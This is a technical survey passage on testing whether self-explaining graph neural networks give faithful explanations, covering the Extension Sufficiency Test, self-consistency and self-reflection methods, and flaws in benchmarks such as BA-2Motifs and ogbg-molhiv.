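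Measures of necessity have a more basic weakness. The classifier depends on the green node as the extractor's signal, so removing the node disrupts the prediction and the explanation counts as necessary. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a test of this type in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*. They mask the most heavily weighted patterns for a class and take a large change in predictions as a sign of faithfulness. Such a test can expose patterns that the model ignores, but it can't show when a pattern the model uses is only a code for the answer. Combining both kinds of measure doesn't help either, since the green node passes both Fid− and Fid+.

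Azzolin and colleagues (2026) therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which allows any part of the complement to disappear:

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big)$$

A high value means some graph between the explanation and the full graph gets a very different prediction. EST takes the maximum because an average could hide one revealing change among many harmless ones.

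Trying every such graph would take too long, so EST draws a limited number at random. Each draw keeps the explanation and drops each node outside it with probability one half, then does the same with the remaining edges outside it. In the graph with six red and four blue nodes, blue gains the majority in about 17% of draws, so 50 draws almost certainly expose the code. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the chance is 1.8% per draw and 59% over 50 draws. With 70 red and 30 blue, the chance over 50 draws is below 0.1%.

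To compare the measures, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN models to predict well while giving explanations known to be unfaithful. They tested each explanation with up to 50 altered graphs. A measure of sufficiency rejected an explanation if any of these graphs changed the prediction, and a measure of necessity rejected it if any left the prediction unchanged. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range over the three models. Higher is better, since all the explanations were unfaithful.

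| Measure | Red-blue graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only measure that never falls far below the best result. Suf does slightly better on molecules, but it also rejects good explanations. A separate check used explanations built to contain everything relevant, such as all the red nodes in a graph with a red majority. Suf rejected 76–93% of these on the red-blue graphs, probably because the new complement often had more blue nodes than the graph had red ones. EST rejected about 1% on the red-blue graphs and 1–7% on the digits.

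EST also helps detect plausible explanations that omit something the model used, such as coloured pixels beside a digit. It rejected 51–54% of these, while RFid− rejected at most 16%.

### What EST can get wrong

EST can reject a faithful explanation because the altered graph is unnatural. Part of a molecule is usually not a valid molecule, and a network may change its prediction only because the graph is unlike any in its training data. EST cannot distinguish this from a change caused by removing something the network relied on. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) accept these false alarms to miss fewer unfaithful explanations.

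The limited number of draws causes the opposite error, since an explanation may pass only by chance. On the red-blue graphs, EST's rejection rate for GSAT rose from about half with 50 draws to about 65% with 1,000.

EST also can't detect redundancy, meaning irrelevant parts included alongside the relevant ones. An explanation that covers the whole graph always passes, because there is nothing outside it to remove.

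With unlimited draws, EST would accept every prime implicant explanation and reject any minimal explanation that is not a prime implicant one. It is still an open question whether a prime implicant explanation can be degenerate.

### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) also trained the three kinds of model with their usual losses to find out whether degenerate explanations arise on their own. The last column of the table describes the runs they examined in detail.

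| Data | Model | Test accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or one blue node |
| Red-blue | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | the violet node or one blue node |
| Red-blue | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet together, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
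| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | individual atoms |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | individual atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole graph |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation or words such as "and" |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |

SMGNN learned its own version of the code on the red-blue graphs. In one run, it highlighted the green and violet nodes for label 0 and no nodes for label 1. EST rejected 99% of the explanations for label 0 in that run, while Fid− rejected none. This is expected from the example, because a graph without red or blue nodes also has label 0.

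On the digits, SMGNN classified 86.8% of the images correctly, but its explanation AUC was 43%, which is below chance. GSAT's explanation AUC was 82.5%. On the sentences, DIR highlighted the comma and the full stop in the negative ones. The dataset's builders had added exactly one of each to every graph, so neither could indicate the sentiment.

The settings probably contributed to these results, because Azzolin and colleagues (2026) tuned the models towards small explanations. On the digits, they made SMGNN's penalties a hundred times stronger than in their standard training, and on the red-blue graphs they cut the share that DIR selects from 50% to 1%. They left GSAT at its standard settings, and EST still rejected most of its explanations on the red-blue graphs and the molecules. However, a single red node is a less misleading explanation than a green one, because it shows a colour that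 matters, even though it leaves out the comparison.

The results for molecules are the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows exactly which atoms the models should have used and the unnatural fragments may have inflated the rejection rates. On the sentences, SMGNN picked out words such as "worst" and "poorly", and EST rejected few of its explanations. The same method can therefore give sensible explanations on one dataset and degenerate ones on another.

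### The same failure in text

The problem was known in text models well before it came up in graphs. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called it degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest example, the generator selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The rationale is short and predicts the label perfectly, but the selected words may be meaningless. A generator could also select a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

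They trained Lei and colleagues' model on descriptions of beers' appearance and found signs of the problem. Under a strict limit on rationale length, the model often selected colour words such as "dark-brown/black color" instead of better rationales such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing", which describe the foam. Most of the descriptions begin with a colour, so the generator could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. This evidence is less clear-cut than a green node, because colour may be relevant to a beer's appeal. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that received the full text.

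Their remedy is to require that the unselected words $R^c$ predict the label less well than the rationale $R$ does:

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\ \ge\ H(Y\mid R)+h$$

Here $h$ is a fixed margin. To enforce this condition, a second classifier, the complement predictor, learns to predict the label from the unselected words, and the generator learns to make it fail. If the rationale is only a code, the real evidence is still in the unselected words, so the complement predictor succeeds.

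The complement predictor helped most in the model at greatest risk of encoding the label. Yu, Chang and colleagues built a generator that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction as an extra input when selecting words, so it can easily encode the label in its selection. With 10% of the words selected, this model was 87.1% accurate, but only 68.4% of its chosen words matched the human annotations. Adding the complement predictor raised the match to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the appearance descriptions, the unselected words alone still gave 73.6% accuracy, down from 85.8% without the complement predictor. Some of this remaining information is unavoidable when a rationale contains only about eight words.

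### Whether the text remedies work on graphs

In principle, a complement predictor would expose the green-violet code, since the complement contains every red and blue node. But the extractor would have to select nearly all of those nodes to remove the label information from the complement, which conflicts with any preference for small explanations. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) add that the method encourages redundant and spurious parts in the rationale, because the extractor has to remove anything that helps predict the label from the complement.

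They also cite DIR's degenerate explanations as a sign that a classifier for the complement may not be enough. This is weak evidence against the remedy of Yu, Chang and colleagues, because DIR's extractor never learns to make the shortcut classifier fail. CAL also lacks a real adversary, because it trains the complement's classifier to be uncertain, which the classifier can do by ignoring its input.

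Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, use two competing generators for each label. One selects evidence from texts that have the label, and the other tries to select equally convincing evidence from texts that don't. A comma is a poor choice for the first generator because the second can easily find one too. The green node would fail for the same reason. But a few red nodes are also easy to find in graphs with a blue majority, so it is unclear what the first generator should select instead. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) object that the method needs three networks for every label and that such games are hard to keep in balance.

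Other remedies transfer less well. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has the generator and the predictor share one encoder. GSAT already does this, and EST still rejected 59.3% of its explanations on the red-blue graphs. Another approach trains a classifier on random selections of the input to learn what each selection actually implies about the label. On the red-blue graphs, this would give the classifier contradictory examples. A random half of the graph with six red and four blue nodes has a blue majority 17% of the time, but it would still be labelled as having a red majority.

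For rules that involve counting, it may work better to remove the need to encode the answer in the explanation, as Azzolin and colleagues (2025) do with a linear channel. The channel increased measured faithfulness almost tenfold in some settings on TopoFeature, whose rule includes a count, but made no clear difference on GOODMotif, whose rule doesn't include one.

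## Whether an explanation survives being explained again

EST tests an explanation by changing the graph around it. A cheaper test is to give the extractor its own rationale as input and see whether it selects the same edges. If it does, the explanation is self-consistent:

$$e(e(G))=e(G)$$

With soft selection, the test compares two sets of edge scores, for example by their average absolute difference.

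Butan-1-ol is a chain of four carbon atoms with a hydroxy group at one end, so it has four bonds, not counting those to hydrogen. Suppose an extractor always gives a carbon–oxygen bond a score of 0.9, and gives a carbon–carbon bond a score of 0.3 times the total weight of the bonds next to it. Every bond has a weight of 1 in the first round, and in the second round its weight is its score from the first.

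| Bond | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (O–C) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2–3 (C–C) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3–4 (C–C) | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 4–5 (C–C) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The average change is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation shrinks from three bonds to one, although the extractor's parameters are the same in both rounds.

### From self-consistency to faithfulness

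Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness but don't train models for it. They mean the kind of faithfulness that Fid− measures, $f(G_S)=f(G)$, where $G_S$ is the rationale. They state that this condition leads to self-consistency.

That direction can fail. Suppose a classifier predicts "alcohol" whenever the carbon–oxygen bond has a weight above 0.5. It makes the same prediction for butan-1-ol in both rounds, yet three of the four scores change. The training method needs the opposite direction, which does hold for a model of the form $f(G)=g(e(G))$. If the extractor returns the same rationale both times, the classifier receives the same input both times:

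$$e(G_S)=e(G)\ \Rightarrow\ f(G_S)=g(e(G_S))=g(e(G))=f(G)$$

So perfect self-consistency guarantees a perfect score on Fid−. It guarantees nothing about stricter tests such as EST.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues first train a model in the usual way. They then freeze the GNN that computes the node representations and fine-tune the classifier and the rest of the extractor. Fine-tuning adds a loss equal to the absolute difference between the first and second sets of scores. The method needs no annotations and works with existing architectures.

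For both SMGNN and GSAT, on four datasets with known rationales, most of the inconsistency was in edges outside the true rationale. Edges inside it kept nearly the same scores. This is why a test that doesn't use the true rationale can still improve explanation AUC.

### Redundant edges

The same group had already found these unstable edges when comparing models instead of rounds. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked why models that differ only in their random seeds give different explanations, and traced the disagreement to redundancy. When the penalty on the rationale's size or information is weak, the rationale can include edges that the prediction doesn't need, and these edges differ from model to model.

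Redundant edges are hard to remove by tuning the penalty. The same penalty applies to every graph in the dataset, so a setting that allows large rationales where they are needed also allows extra edges in graphs with small ones. Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy doesn't help much, since redundant edges rarely lower accuracy.

The proposed remedy, Explanation Ensemble, combines the explanations of several independently trained models. If five models all score the carbon–oxygen bond in a larger molecule at 0.9, and each also scores a different carbon–carbon bond at 0.9 and all other carbon–carbon bonds at 0, averaging leaves the carbon–oxygen bond at 0.9 and lowers those five carbon–carbon bonds to 0.18. But an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as a single model, and it can't remove a mistake that all five share.

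### Why the second set of scores differs

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues say that message passing directly causes the inconsistency. An edge's score depends partly on messages from the surrounding graph, so weakening the surrounding edges can change the score, as it did for the carbon–carbon bonds above.

This doesn't explain why some edges hardly change. Tai, Liu and colleagues suggest that a trained extractor treats edges in three ways. Some carry a positive signal and always score high, some carry a negative signal and always score low, and the rest get whatever score their surroundings produce. A penalty on the rationale acts as a budget $K$ for the sum of the scores. They prove that the scores stay within the budget with probability at least $q$ if

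$$K\ \ge\ |E_p|\mu_p+|E_n|\mu_n+|E_c|\left(\mu_c+\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\right)$$

Here $E_p$, $E_n$ and $E_c$ are the positive, negative and context-driven edges, and each $\mu$ is the average score in its group. Context-driven edges use more of the budget because their scores are unpredictable, so a tight budget should push useless edges into the negative group.

The inequality is too loose to add much to that intuition. At $q=0.8$ the square root is 2, so the formula sets aside at least 1 for every context-driven edge. No edge can score more than 1, so setting aside exactly 1 for each would already guarantee that the total stays within budget.

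The experimental support comes from SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. For each edge, Tai, Liu and colleagues compared the change in its score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. Under weak penalties, the two were more strongly correlated for edges outside the true rationale than for edges inside it. As the penalty grew, edges inside the rationale also became more sensitive to their surroundings. At the strongest setting, the correlation could be higher inside the rationale than outside it, but accuracy also dropped sharply.

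A simpler account would also fit much of this. The edges of a house or a cycle are adjacent, so if they all score high in the first round, their surroundings stay nearly intact in the second, and their scores would be stable without any special signal. Neighbouring edges also share a node, so their scores tend to move together whatever the cause. Tai, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three groups from behaviour and have no causal proof that they exist.

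### Lowering the scores that change

The practical method, Self-Denoising, doesn't depend on that theory. It runs the extractor twice and lowers each first-round score $m$ according to how much it changed, $\Delta$:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

With a strength of $\eta=1$, the four bonds of butan-1-ol finally score 0.90, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.26. The method can also correct a wrong ranking. Suppose an important edge scores 0.6 and changes by 0.05, while a useless one scores 0.7 and changes by 0.3. With $\eta=1$ their scores become 0.57 and 0.49, which puts the important edge first. Any $\eta$ above about 0.56 would also put it first.

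If $\eta$ is too large, it suppresses important edges that are slightly unstable and gives the classifier graphs unlike those it was trained on. To choose $\eta$, Tai, Liu and colleagues retrain only the classifier for ten epochs on the corrected scores and compare validation accuracy. They report that 0.5 or 1 usually works.

The table shows explanation AUC (in %) with a GIN backbone before any correction, after Self-Denoising, and after the consistency training described earlier. "GAT" here is an extractor trained with only the classification loss. Mutagenicity has the same kind of labels as Mutag.

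| Method | Benzene, original | Benzene, denoised | Benzene, trained | Mutagenicity, original | Mutagenicity, denoised | Mutagenicity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

With this backbone, Self-Denoising improved explanation AUC in all 16 combinations of method and dataset, though often by less than a point. With two other backbones, GSAT's explanations on BA-2Motifs got very slightly worse. Applying Self-Denoising before Explanation Ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to correct errors on partly different edges.

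Consistency training gave larger gains on Benzene for every method except GAT. On Mutagenicity it lowered GAT's AUC by ten points.

### Self-reflection

Repeated scoring can also go on for more than two rounds. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues borrow the idea from language models that review their own answers. They start with a weight of 1 on every edge, $Z^{(0)}=1$, and in each round multiply the current weights by the extractor's new scores:

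$$Z^{(t)}=e\big(G\odot Z^{(t-1)}\big)\cdot Z^{(t-1)}$$

Here $e$ returns only the scores, and $G\odot Z$ is the graph with its edges weighted by $Z$. No score is above 1, so an edge's weight can't rise from one round to the next. Even if the extractor scores an unfamiliar, heavily weakened graph wrongly, it can't bring back an edge that scored low in the previous round.

After two rounds, the bond scores for butan-1-ol are 0.81, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.05. The carbon–oxygen bond falls from 0.90 to 0.81 even though the extractor gave it 0.90 both times, because the two scores are multiplied. If every score repeated exactly, the second round would square them all, leaving their order and the explanation AUC unchanged. Self-reflection can therefore improve explanation AUC only where the extractor's scores change between rounds.

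Cai and colleagues applied the method to trained GSAT models without further training. They also fine-tuned models for two rounds, using the classification loss and a consistency loss that penalises the difference between the weights after each round. The table shows explanation AUC followed by test accuracy (both in %) on Spurious-Motif at $b=0.9$. The models in the last column were fine-tuned with GSAT's original loss.

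| Backbone | GSAT | Self-reflection | Fine-tuned, consistency loss | Fine-tuned, GSAT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 71.97 / 44.22 | 80.49 / 43.99 | 80.07 / 42.47 | 82.28 / 44.43 |
| LE | 72.30 / 41.27 | 74.88 / 40.82 | 73.82 / 43.45 | 73.33 / 40.15 |
| PNA | 88.66 / 61.40 | 87.41 / 55.70 | 81.12 / 59.44 | 84.58 / 56.74 |

With GIN, explanation AUC rises by 8.5 points because the model ranks the motif's edges higher than before, but accuracy stays near 44%, so better explanations did not come with better use of the motif. The classifier had also never been trained on weights multiplied over two rounds.

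Some of the 8.5 points may not come from self-reflection, because the GSAT figures for GIN are from Miao and colleagues' 2022 paper, whereas Cai and colleagues trained their own networks. The first round of self-reflection is plain GSAT, so the fair comparison is between rounds of the same network. Cai and colleagues describe explanation AUC as relatively stable across those rounds, and an 8.5-point jump would not fit well with that description.

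They also tried replacing the weights in each round instead of multiplying them. Accuracy and explanation AUC then stayed flat or gradually declined with every backbone and level of bias, so the second set of scores, used alone, is no better than the first. Multiplication may help because an edge has to score well in both rounds to stay near the top, much as an ensemble favours edges that several models agree on.

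With more rounds, performance tended to peak and then decline slightly, and the peak came later when bias was higher. For PNA at $b=0.9$, accuracy rose sharply in the fourth round while explanation AUC fell.

The case for the consistency loss is mixed. It beat GSAT's original loss on both measures with LE at every level of bias, and with GIN at $b=0.5$ and $b=0.7$. The original loss did better on both measures with GIN at $b=0.9$, and gave PNA a higher explanation AUC at all three levels. One possible reason is that fine-tuning with the consistency loss drops GSAT's penalty. For an edge with a first-round score of $z$ and a second-round score of $\tilde z$, the consistency loss over two rounds is

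$$|z-z\tilde z|=z(1-\tilde z)$$

The consistency loss is zero if the first score is 0 or the second is 1. An extractor that gives every edge a score of 1 therefore has zero consistency loss, and its classifier receives the whole graph. Starting from a trained GSAT model and stopping after ten epochs probably keeps the network from reaching that solution, but the loss does not rule it out.

The formula also shows that "consistent" has two meanings. Tai, Zhong and colleagues want the second score to equal the first, so 0.9 followed by 0.9 is perfectly consistent. Cai and colleagues want the product to stay the same, which requires a second score of 1 for every edge with nonzero weight. The two meanings agree only when every score is 0 or 1.

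### The reported gain on ogbg-molhiv

Cai and colleagues report their most striking result on ogbg-molhiv, a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. They list 77.59% for GSAT with GIN and 96.88% when self-reflection is added, and they suggest that self-reflection removes reliance on spurious patterns.

The two figures almost certainly use different measures. Cai and colleagues say they measured prediction AUC on this dataset, but they label the result as accuracy in their table heading and as "over 96% accuracy" in their appendix. The distinction matters because active molecules are rare. They make up barely 3.5% of the whole dataset, according to *A Python library for efficient computation of molecular fingerprints* (2024). Nearly 97% of the test molecules are inactive, so a model that called every molecule inactive would have that accuracy and a prediction AUC of 50%.

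GSAT's figure is consistent with prediction AUC. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) standardised the dataset and its scaffold split, and the best GIN it tested reached a prediction AUC of about 77%. With a random split, which is easier, the GIN reached 82.7%. The top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard, from March 2026, has 84.8%. A prediction AUC of 97% would be 12 points higher than that.

The self-reflection figures appear to be accuracies. All six, from three backbones with and without fine-tuning, lie between 96.76% and 96.88%, close to the share of inactive molecules. GSAT's results vary by more than two points across the same backbones. A model that always predicts "inactive" would score about the same as the six models, so these figures are no evidence of a gain, though the models may have learned something about HIV.

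The same doubt applies to two smaller molecular datasets, where Cai and colleagues report losses. On molbace, which concerns inhibitors of an enzyme, the figure for GIN drops from 73.83% to 68.25% with self-reflection and to 61.83% after fine-tuning. They attribute such losses to weak spurious correlations in the data, but if the measure changed here too, performance may not have fallen.

### Consistent explanations that are wrong

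Cai and colleagues justify the consistency loss with a theorem about an extractor that runs for several rounds. The goal is to make the last subgraph as informative about the label as possible while keeping the information in each round's subgraph under a limit. The theorem states that at least one of the best solutions has the same weights in every round. The proof repeats the best weights for a single round, assuming that the extractor is flexible enough to produce them.

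The theorem doesn't imply their conclusion that a network which performs well under self-reflection must be consistent. Another extractor could keep a few extra edges in the first round, staying within the limit, and drop them in the second. It would end with the same subgraph and be equally good, but inconsistent.

An explanation can survive being explained again and still be wrong. Suppose an extractor for Spurious-Motif gives every edge of the base a score of 1 and every other edge 0. In the second round it receives only the base and selects it again. Its consistency loss is zero, and its prediction is the same in both rounds, so it also passes Fid−. Yet its explanation AUC is 0%. Multiplying the scores from the two rounds doesn't help, because the motif's scores are already zero. In a milder case, where the base scores 0.9 and the motif 0.6 in both rounds, multiplication widens the gap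 to 0.81 against 0.36.

On Mutagenicity, consistency training gave GAT explanations that were consistent but had little content. The average edge score was 99.99%, so the rationale was practically the whole molecule. Fid− was perfect and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.0% to 93.7%, but explanation AUC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. Adding a size penalty lowered the average score to 9.6% and raised explanation AUC to 98.3%. With that penalty GAT becomes SMGNN, and Tai, Liu and colleagues report identical results for the two.

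The green-violet code from the red-blue graphs would pass half the time. When red is the majority, the extractor receives only the green node in the second round. It counts no red or blue nodes, treats this as a tie, and highlights green again. When blue is the majority, the extractor receives only the violet node in the second round. It again finds a tie and tries to highlight a green node that is no longer there, which exposes the code.

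## What the benchmarks measure

An explanation can be consistent and still be wrong, so researchers also need datasets for which they know the correct explanation. Explanation AUC measures agreement with it. Dataset builders may define the correct explanation by planting a motif, applying a rule from chemistry or marking the visible strokes of a digit. Some popular datasets have no marked rationale.

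### Where the right answers come from

BA-2Motifs and similar datasets have known correct explanations because their builders attach the motifs to a random Barabási–Albert graph (hence "BA"), in which new nodes tend to join well-connected ones. A high explanation AUC on these datasets shows that the extractor can separate a regular shape from an irregular base, but not that it could find the rationale in a real molecule. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) argues that such datasets are too easy and lead researchers to overestimate explainers.

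Benzene and Mutag both contain real molecules, but the marked rationale is more certain in Benzene, where the ring determines the label by definition. In Mutag, the marked NO₂ and NH₂ groups are the accepted chemical explanation, which may be incomplete. According to Fontanesi and colleagues (2025), a version of the related dataset Mutagenicity also marks aliphatic halides, nitroso groups and azo groups. An extractor that highlights a nitroso group would therefore gain points on that version and lose them on Mutag. The groups in Mutag are also easy to recognise from their atoms, as Xin and colleagues point out, so a score of 99% there is weak evidence that an extractor can find more complex rationales.

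MNIST-75sp consists of handwritten digits, each divided into small patches that become the nodes of a graph. The true rationale is the ink, defined as every patch with a nonzero pixel value. Ranking the patches by brightness therefore gives a perfect score without any knowledge of digits. The definition can also penalise a reasonable explanation, because a 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, and those gaps count as background. In GSAT's original evaluation, DIR's explanation AUC on this dataset was only 32%, although it classified 88.5% of the images correctly. DIR therefore tended to score background patches higher than ink, but it is unclear whether the high-scoring background patches were informative gaps or irrelevant.

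The molecules in ogbg-molhiv and the sentences in Graph-SST2 have no marked rationales, so researchers can report only prediction scores and show example pictures. A high score shows that the model kept enough information to predict well, but not that it made a sensible selection or any selection at all, since GSAT has returned whole sentences as explanations. The scores also differ little between methods. In the same evaluation on Graph-SST2, an ordinary GIN was 82.7% accurate, GSAT 83.0% and DIR 82.3%, and each figure varied by more than half a point between runs.

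### The case against planted answers

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object to judging explainers by planted answers, because a trained network may not use them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their main reasons.

A network can treat one label as its default. On BA-2Motifs, it could detect only houses and predict "cycle" whenever it finds none. The default would be stored in a bias term, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. The cycle would then play no part in the prediction, and an explainer that correctly left it out would lose points.

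A trivial method, such as highlighting the nearest neighbours of the node in question, can also score well without explaining the network's reasoning. An explanation can score badly because the network predicts poorly or because its architecture forces it to use other parts of the graph. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) accepts these objections and agrees that the comparison is incorrect when the network doesn't rely on the marked rationale.

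A network may also use only part of a motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists synthetic data generation among the field's common pitfalls, and BA-2Motifs illustrates why. Its base graphs are trees, which have no cycles, so a triangle occurs only in graphs with a house. A network could detect the triangle and ignore the house's other three edges. An explanation that gave the triangle's edges a score of 1 and all other edges 0 would then be perfectly faithful, but its AUC would be only 75%, because half of the house's edges would score higher than every edge outside the house and the other half would tie with them.

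### A second right answer in BA-2Motifs

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that BA-2Motifs can be solved without recognising either motif. Every graph has 25 nodes, but graphs with a house have 26 edges and the others have 25, because a house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five. The average degree (the mean number of neighbours per node) is therefore always 2.08 for one label and 2 for the other, so a network can classify every graph correctly by computing this average.

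Three kinds of network classified every training and test graph in the dataset correctly. Two of them, GIN and GraphConv, learn separate weights for each round of message passing. The third, a graph echo state network (GESN), repeats a single layer with fixed random weights, and only its final classifier is trained.

Fontanesi and colleagues applied two post-hoc explainers to find out which rule each network had learned. Integrated gradients (IG) measures how the output responds as the node features change from a blank baseline to their actual values. Class activation mapping (CAM) splits the output into a sum of contributions from the nodes. The team compared the resulting node scores with the planted motif and with a second, degree-based answer, which marks the nodes with more than three neighbours. The table shows the AUC for each comparison.

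| Network | Explainer | AUC against the motif (%) | AUC against the degree answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | IG | 77.6 | 100 |
| GESN | CAM | 76.9 | 100 |
| GIN | IG | 100 | 41.2 |
| GIN | CAM | 91.1 | 81.2 |
| GraphConv | IG | 89.3 | 95.8 |
| GraphConv | CAM | 84.3 | 96.5 |

The GESN probably learned the degree rule, since its explanations from both explainers match the degree answer perfectly. Comparing them only with the motif would have made the explainers look mediocre. GIN appears to have learned the motif. Fontanesi and colleagues (2024) group GraphConv with GIN, but on this dataset GraphConv's explanations match the degree answer better.

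This evidence is indirect, because it relies on explainers to reveal what the networks used, and explainers are what the benchmark is supposed to test. Fontanesi and colleagues also suspect that gradient methods favour nodes with many neighbours when the node features carry no information, as in this benchmark. A more direct test would be to add one edge to the base of a graph with a cycle. The cycle would remain, but the graph would have 26 edges, so a network that relied on average degree should change its prediction.

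The same shortcut exists in two of the other three datasets tested. The exception is HouseColors, where the colour of a house determines the label. On that dataset, IG and CAM scored 94% or more against the planted answer for all three networks.

### Why researchers still use planted answers

Faber and colleagues' objection applies mainly to faithfulness. If a network uses average degree, a low explanation AUC doesn't show that its explanation is unfaithful. But checking plausibility directly requires knowing the true rationale. A chemist who wants to discover which group makes a molecule soluble needs a method that has already found such groups in data where the answer was known.

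Measures that don't require a known rationale have limits too. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which is impossible. Researchers can test whether an explanation is necessary and sufficient without knowing the true one, but they still need a reason to trust the test. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) justifies such a measure by showing that it ranks explainers in much the same order as known rationales do, on two artificial datasets and one of molecules. The case for the measure therefore depends partly on known rationales, which it is meant to replace.

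Faber and colleagues also still use known answers. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* introduces three artificial datasets, Infection, Community and Saturation, which are meant to avoid the pitfalls. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* introduces ShapeGGen, a program with the same purpose that generates graphs together with their rationales. In that paper's experiments, leading explainers failed on graphs with large rationales, a weakness that wouldn't show up in a benchmark with only small motifs.

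### Very high and very low scores

BA-2Motifs has little room left for improvement. A graph with a house has six motif edges and 20 others, which makes 120 pairs of one motif edge and one other edge, so ranking one pair in the wrong order lowers the AUC by about 0.8 points. With GIN, Xin and colleagues list 98.85% for GSAT and 99.57% for TopInG, a difference of less than one pair per graph.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) includes a baseline that inverts the scores of the true rationale, which would give an explanation AUC of 0%. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, PGExplainer came close to that on three datasets, scoring 3.14% on BA-HouseOrGrid, 4.26% on Benzene and 10.36% on BA-HouseAndGrid. In all three, one of the labels means that a motif or ring is missing, which may be related to the reversal. But the same is true of Mutag, where PGExplainer scored 61%. A sign error in the code would also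 produce such low scores.

Explanation AUC and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In GSAT's original evaluation on Spurious-Motif, with GIN and $b=0.9$, starting from an already trained network raised its explanation AUC from 72.0% to 83.6% but lowered its test accuracy from 44.2% to 39.7%. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* suggests that the two can diverge when a model concentrates on a few strong edges, which helps it predict, while weaker edges of the true rationale drop in the ranking. Explanation AUC gives every true edge equal weight, so it falls even if the strong edges are enough for correct classification.

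### Spurious-Motif across papers and backbones

Spurious-Motif leaves more room for improvement, but its scores depend heavily on who ran the experiment and which backbone they used. The table shows results at $b=0.9$. The 2022 figures come from GSAT's original evaluation, the 2025 figures from Xin and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*.

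| Method | Backbone | Year | Explanation AUC (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | GIN | 2022 | 71.97 | 44.22 |
| GSAT | PNA | 2022 | 88.66 | 57.01 |
| GSAT | GIN | 2025 | 65.25 | 45.39 |
| GSAT | CIN++ | 2025 | 80.24 | 65.90 |
| TopInG | GIN | 2025 | 80.82 | 50.21 |
| TopInG | CIN++ | 2025 | 92.82 | 77.68 |
| GSAT | LE | 2026 | 72.30 | 41.27 |
| GSAT with self-reflection | GIN | 2026 | 80.49 | 43.99 |

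GSAT with GIN has an explanation AUC of 71.97% in one paper and 65.25% in another. The lower figure seems to predate 2025, because the GSAT scores listed by Xin and colleagues match those of Chen and colleagues (2024) to the first decimal place on all four datasets the two papers share, and so probably come from the same runs. Both the 2022 and the 2024 figures are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The gap of 6.7 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Differences in the settings, the code or the generated graphs could explain it.

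Accuracy also varies between papers. In 2022, GSAT reached 53.1% at $b=0.9$ with the backbone of Wu and colleagues. The 2026 rerun used the same type of backbone, LE, and reached 41.3%. Its accuracy was also about 11 points lower at both weaker levels of bias.

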